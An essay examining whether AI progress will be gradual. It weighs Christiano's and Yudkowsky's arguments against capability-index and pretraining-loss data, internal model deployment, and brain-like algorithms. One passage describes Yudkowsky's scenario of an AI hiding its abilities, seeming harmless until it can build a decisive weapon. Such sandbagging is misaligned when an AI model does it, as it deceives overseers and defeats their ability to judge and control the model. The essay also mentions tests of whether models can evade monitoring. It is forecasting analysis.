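Paul Christiano has given the most careful defence of the claim that AI progress will be gradual. He argues that if a company can build something this year, somebody could probably have built a slightly worse version last year, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely useful machine is still very useful. Because people will pay to have it early, he expects investment to produce a series of less capable but already valuable systems before any transformative one. Language models offer a way to test this argument, because companies have sold a long series of them and have recently published some internal measurements.

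### A forecast about the world economy

Christiano turned the argument into a testable forecast. He expects world output to double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and to have an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. When *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* described the forecast in 2022, world output was doubling about every 25 years.

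| Time to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Christiano would be right if output grew by 10%, 20%, 25% and 30% in four successive years, slightly more than doubling, and then doubled again in the fifth year alone. A jump in annual growth straight from 3% to 100% would prove him wrong. Output has not yet doubled within either four years or one year.

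Christiano's evidence was that technologies and economies usually grow gradually. British output rose along a smooth curve through the Industrial Revolution, and ships, computers and chess programs improved fairly steadily. He applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, arguing that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it, and will already speed up research. Anthropic recently doubled its pace with AI doing part of the work, which looks like that mediocre stage. Still, at the time of the debate Christiano gave a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three.

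Christiano's forecast about economic output is a poor guide to concept formation. Output depends on factories, customers and permits as well as ideas, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would add almost nothing to it. Machines could go from subhuman to superhuman at forming concepts, the ability that matters most, while the world economy was still growing at 3% a year, and Christiano could still win his bet about output.

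### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky accepted that progress might look gradual in retrospect to someone who had learned which quantity to plot. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Researchers publish a minor paper about a benchmark in the year it rises from 5 to 15, but all of society changes in the year it rises from 66 to 200. People living through those years would not experience the improvement as steady.

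Yudkowsky also thought that economic statistics might miss the intermediate systems. Governments can keep self-driving cars off the road for years, but a dangerous AI does not need their approval. He said in earnest that AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car. An AI might also hide its abilities. If its IQ were 200 and doubled every six months, and it needed 800 to build a decisive weapon, its best plan would be to seem harmless for a year. Economic output would then grow more slowly than its abilities allowed until the AI stopped pretending.

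Yudkowsky's deeper disagreement was about where big advances come from. He expected transformative AI to depend on a missing idea, as the aeroplane and Bitcoin had, and a version without that idea to be worth very little. The Wright brothers did not succeed by quadrupling the wingspan of an aeroplane that had failed, and no one had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions.

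He also objected to extrapolating from growth curves that human minds produced. Engineers used to double transistor density about every 18 months. If minds a million times faster did the same work, and only thinking took time, the next doubling would take 47 seconds. In practice, building and testing the chips would take most of the time, so the example mainly shows that a steady trend can change when its causes do.

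Each of them had favourable examples, and one can always find more. AI Impacts more usefully searched the history of technology for jumps. It found ten events that were clearly worth more than 100 years of earlier progress on at least one measure, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. The ten include the first nuclear weapons, which depended on a new idea, and the *Great Eastern*, whose builders simply chose to make a far larger ship. Because AI Impacts looked for likely candidates, the count doesn't measure how often jumps occur. The search does show that large jumps happen and that they are unusual enough for Christiano's view to be a sensible starting point.

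### The capability index

The longest broad record of language models' progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale. No benchmark lasts long enough by itself, since early models fail nearly all of a hard test and later ones pass nearly all of an easy test. The index joins overlapping tests together. A statistical procedure estimates an ability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and steepness *s* for each test, so that the model's expected score is

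1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

If *s* is 1, a model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Adding one unit of ability at a time raises the score to 73%, then 88%, then 95%. These steps are equal gains in ability under the formula, an assumption that is convenient but impossible to check. A different formula would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others, so a straight line on the index is weaker evidence of steady progress than it looks.

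From September 2024 the best score rose by about 14 points a year. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record from 169 to 174, which Epoch AI considered ahead of the trend. Even if the whole gain had come overnight, it would equal only about four months of progress at the earlier rate, and AI Impacts counts a jump as moderate only if it equals at least ten years. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly equalled the record within days. On this measure, progress in 2026 was fast but not abrupt, and the leading companies stayed close together, as Christiano would expect.

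The pace of progress had already changed once. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* connects the change to several things companies did within a few months. They used more computing power when models answered questions, relied more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and had models reason at length before answering. Three of Epoch AI's four measures of progress accelerated around then. The fourth, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, fitted a single straight line throughout.

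WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress on it did not accelerate, and Epoch AI suggests this is because companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. If models had become much better at forming concepts in general, that should also have helped them with unfamiliar problems and few attempts. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML therefore suggests that the 2024 acceleration came mostly from practice on particular kinds of work.

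The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, found that the bend looks different when the companies are considered separately. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. The industry as a whole sped up only once, when OpenAI did, and Anthropic later caught up with a similar acceleration. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may have had the same cause as OpenAI's, the large-scale use of reinforcement learning to teach reasoning.

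METR attributed most of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI doing research, though with great uncertainty. If that is the cause, the rate of progress should keep rising as the models improve. A new training method would instead raise the rate to a new level and leave it there, because a company can adopt the method only once. Anthropic's public record is too short to show which explanation is right. METR saw much more, but says that a good deal of the evidence Anthropic redacted also had several plausible interpretations.

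Benchmarks may also exaggerate how much useful ability is growing. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google. From June to October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could finish 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. Naam points out that benchmarks usually need answers a machine can mark, which favours tidy problems over the messy ones people meet at work. Deciding which new concepts are worth having is among the hardest kinds of work to mark.

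### OpenAI's pretraining loss

A language model learns first by predicting text, which is called pretraining, and then by reinforcement learning. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reported the prediction loss of the company's models at the end of pretraining, measured on part of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on. The unit is log-perplexity, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Raising *e* to the power of minus the log-perplexity gives the typical probability of the right token.

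| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5's fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4's productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Nine months of progress at the later rate equals more than five years at the earlier one. By AI Impacts' formula, OpenAI was therefore about four and a half years ahead of its old trend by November. That is more than ten times as far as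 Claude Fable 5.2 could have been ahead of the trend in the index.

Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the loss fell by about 0.08. As Mowshowitz points out, it then hardly moved for almost three years, until GPT-5.2, apart from one larger model, GPT-4.5. The figures fit a step, a long plateau and a steep descent better than a slow, steady decline that later sped up. The size of the acceleration depends a good deal on averaging the plateau with the step before it.

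There is also an ordinary explanation for the descent. Replying to METR in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to make larger pretraining runs work, and that once it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research and unused computing power within a few months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the first of these models as the result of two years of research. gw does not claim to know that this explanation is right, but thinks any more exciting one should have to improve on it. OpenAI likewise attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models.

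Some of the pattern could be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures do not correct for this. If the new method produces 5% fewer tokens for the same code, each token carries more information and is harder to predict. If a model compressed the code as well as before, its loss would still rise from 0.91 to 0.96, enough to hide about two years of progress at the earlier rate. That would make the plateau look flatter than it was, but it couldn't explain the descent in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its method again. The philosopher Toby Ord worried more generally that the curve's shape was an artefact, and OpenAI admits that the test set is small.

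Rivals seem to have kept fairly close to OpenAI's progress. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 model on the same code, divided into tokens the same way, and obtained 0.819, about the same as the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. So the decline in scores looks more like a change that several well-funded companies could make than like one laboratory's secret, which Yudkowsky's scenario would require.

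A more serious problem for the gradualist claim is that nobody knew in advance which abilities each reduction in loss would bring; "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted this, Yudkowsky said. Pachocki had posed open problems to OpenAI's models for more than a year before one with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve them in quick succession. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be, and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them. Going from 0.76 to that range takes five or six months at the recent rate, compared with about three years at the old rate.

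Mowshowitz doubts that the lower loss necessarily caused the mathematical results, since nearly everything about the models was improving at once. Even so, the episode is a problem for a company that hopes to learn about its next model from the present one. If the company knew the next model's loss, it still wouldn't know which problems that model could suddenly solve.

### Where the two measures disagree

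In December Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied to Pachocki with the company's own loss curve. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) explains that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of loss with Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
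|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The index rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, although the loss barely changed. At 14 points a year, that gain would take more than a year and a half. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of it to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had almost identical losses, while their index scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

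This partly explains how the index could rise so steadily while the loss did not improve as steadily. Reinforcement learning supplied most of OpenAI's progress during the plateau, and pretraining began to contribute again in 2026. Hanson and Christiano would both recognize this pattern, in which a company shifts its effort to another source of improvement when one runs low, and the total can look smoother than any of the parts.

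Pachocki says that pretraining creates the model's intelligence and the later stages draw out abilities already latent in it. If he is right, a language model forms most of its concepts in pretraining and learns to use them well through reinforcement learning. A fall in loss would then be better evidence of new concepts than a rise in the index. But AlphaZero learned king safety and mobility without pretraining, so reinforcement learning can form concepts too. It may also do so in language models, and a loss that the company measured before reinforcement learning would not reflect those concepts.

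Neither number measures concept formation directly. A model can gain many points on the index by making fewer mistakes with familiar concepts, because long problems with all-or-nothing scoring heavily reward reliability. A model can also lower its loss on engineers' code, perhaps only by learning the concepts engineers already have more thoroughly. A better concept than theirs would lower the loss only if it helped to predict what they wrote.

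Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, either. It is above zero because some of what programmers write is arbitrary and can't be fully predicted. If this floor were 0.3, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about a quarter of the avoidable error, and if it were 0.6, about half. OpenAI expects small reductions in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, so the loss curve could flatten just as concept formation began to improve fastest.

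### Models the public has not seen

Christiano's argument assumes that a company profits from a better model by selling it. A company can also profit by keeping the model and using it to build the next one, and the case for doing so gets stronger as models become better at research. Companies also have safety reasons for holding models back. The intermediate systems would still exist and be valuable, but outsiders would learn little from them.

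Suppose a company improves by 29 points a year on Anthropic's index, roughly the trend that METR's graph shows for Anthropic's recent models. If the company uses each model internally for six months before selling it, customers are always 14.5 points behind, which is about a year of progress at the industry's earlier pace. If it withholds one generation and releases the next a year after its last product, customers see a 29-point rise in a day, while staff saw the same rise in several steps.

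Anthropic's record may contain an example, since its acceleration is clear only with the unreleased models included. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways, with mixed results. The points also fit a substantial jump with Claude Mythos, a new and stronger line of models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. Two of the unreleased models appear to be versions of models Anthropic sold on the same dates, with scores less than two points apart, so they add little independent evidence. A few more data points could favour either reading.

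Well-informed outsiders had seen the products on sale and still underestimated the acceleration METR found inside Anthropic. METR's central estimate was that the company's overall pace had risen to about twice the earlier rate. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

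Holding models back can create a jump, but it can also hide one if the company sells restricted versions and lifts the restrictions gradually. The pace of product releases therefore can't confirm or refute the gradualist claim. Testing the claim would require the dates on which the models finished training and results from tests that the company did not choose. Kaplan's proposals would partly meet this need. According to IT之家, he favours resident outside auditors, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model internally to develop its successor.

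### A different learning algorithm

All of this evidence is about language models, and Steven Byrnes doubts that they will become superintelligent. In 2025 he argued that the human brain, and the cortex in particular, runs a fairly simple general learning algorithm that nobody has yet reproduced. Language models get much of their ability by imitating what people wrote, whereas a brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as a child does. It would therefore be unimpressive until its algorithm was nearly right.

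Byrnes guesses that once such a system does anything that looks like early AGI, developers will need between zero and 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence. By his account, the scenario *AI 2027* puts the same gap at millions of person-years. He thinks the estimates differ because most forecasters imagine engineers, or AIs, adapting a system to one job after another. Eight billion people share basically one brain design, and someone who wants to learn industrial design can just learn it. An AI with a comparable algorithm could learn any field the same way, without anybody adapting it.

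Byrnes did not put it this way, but his algorithm would form concepts in any subject from experience, as Yudkowsky's view seems to require. An imperfect version might form so few useful concepts that no customer would want it. There would be no reason to expect a working version to be limited to the concepts people have. Even years of smooth improvement in language models would then give little warning of it, because language models are a different kind of system.

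Christiano's natural answer is that if such a powerful algorithm existed, someone seeking the rewards would already have found a crude version. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies seldom appear years later than they could have, but he offers a few exceptions, including Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases, and an unusually shaped baseball bat that became popular only in 2025. Pachocki gives Byrnes better support when he says that researchers in his own field, deep learning, have often missed simple insights for years despite enormous rewards for finding them.

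Greenblatt has a stronger reply, which holds even if no one has found the algorithm yet. Greenblatt argues that before developers have a complete version, they will have a less efficient one, which they can combine with language models or train partly on human text. The combination would be useful early and would become part of the existing trend. The first working version would probably also need an enormous data centre. Greenblatt expects someone to automate large parts of AI research in such a data centre more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer.

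Byrnes doubts that imitation would help. Training a language model on what people say in a certain situation makes it more likely to produce the same words there. A clever person who hears a colleague say something odd may instead ask what the colleague means, and Byrnes thinks that a reflex to repeat the remark would get in the way of understanding it. Greenblatt answers that language models learn more than phrases from imitation. For instance, training on miscellaneous computer code improves their work in different settings. Since then, language models that began by imitating text have proved results in research mathematics that nobody had written down, which favours Greenblatt on this point.

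Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagree about what would slow the last stage. Byrnes can't think of a bottleneck that would hold a system below superintelligence for long but still let it do impressive things. Greenblatt thinks inefficiency could be one. An early system might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning to match the best experts, and he thinks improving the algorithms enough to close that gap would take a while. He points out that the core of a modern language model can be explained in about 30 pages, yet researchers needed many years to get from the basic idea to today's systems. Crossing the human range in Go also took much more computing power. He expects the takeoff to last from six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade.

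One of Byrnes's readers argued that evolution can only keep changes that help immediately, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that were each useful when they appeared. The reader concluded that engineers should be able to sell partial versions too. Another reader replied that inventors developed the steam engine through a series of cruder engines that all worked, but somebody who copied a modern one piece by piece might have nothing that ran until the last piece was in place. AI developers could face the same situation if they copy a finished brain instead of retracing its evolution.

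On balance, Greenblatt's case is stronger for usefulness, since companies now have a strong incentive to add a promising component to a product that already earns money. It is less convincing for concept formation. To notice a precursor, someone has to recognise that a weak system is promising, and the AI agents that Epoch AI and others tested tended to drop good ideas after a few poor results, as human researchers also do. Even on Greenblatt's timetable, the whole change could happen within two or three product releases.

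### A series of disruptions

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind examine how AI might go from human level to superintelligence, which they describe as exceeding the abilities of large human organisations. They write that it may be inaccurate to expect the arrival of AGI to cause a single transformative step. A better description might be a series of transformative changes, as AI brings breakthroughs in one area of science and technology after another. They also do not rule out a plateau near human level.

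Their argument starts from effective computing power, which combines hardware with the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. They estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Together, these increase effective computing power about 11-fold a year, which they round down to 10, so it would grow a thousandfold in three years. They add that the efficiency gains have come largely from many small changes and less from breakthroughs such as the transformer, as Hanson would have predicted.

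The effect of the extra computing power on ability is much less certain. Ability would rise in a straight line if each equal gain required ten times as much computing power, or tenfold every year if it grew in proportion to computing power. Genewein and colleagues leave open both possibilities and anything between them, and note that recursive self-improvement could make growth faster still until some friction slowed it.

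One of the frictions in the report, according to the summary *Google DeepMind Maps the Path From AGI to Superintelligence* (ypyl, 2026), is an "Abstraction Barrier", the difficulty of discovering genuinely new concepts from raw data. If the barrier is real, more computing power would for some time bring more and cheaper thinking with the concepts people already have.

Falling computing costs alone could transform the economy. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, and almost any company could afford what only the largest laboratories can do now. People would live through several disruptions, each with visible warning signs, and none would require a machine that forms better concepts than people do. If a later system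 did form better concepts, the companies selling AI would have long experience of managing rapid change, but only with systems that used human concepts.
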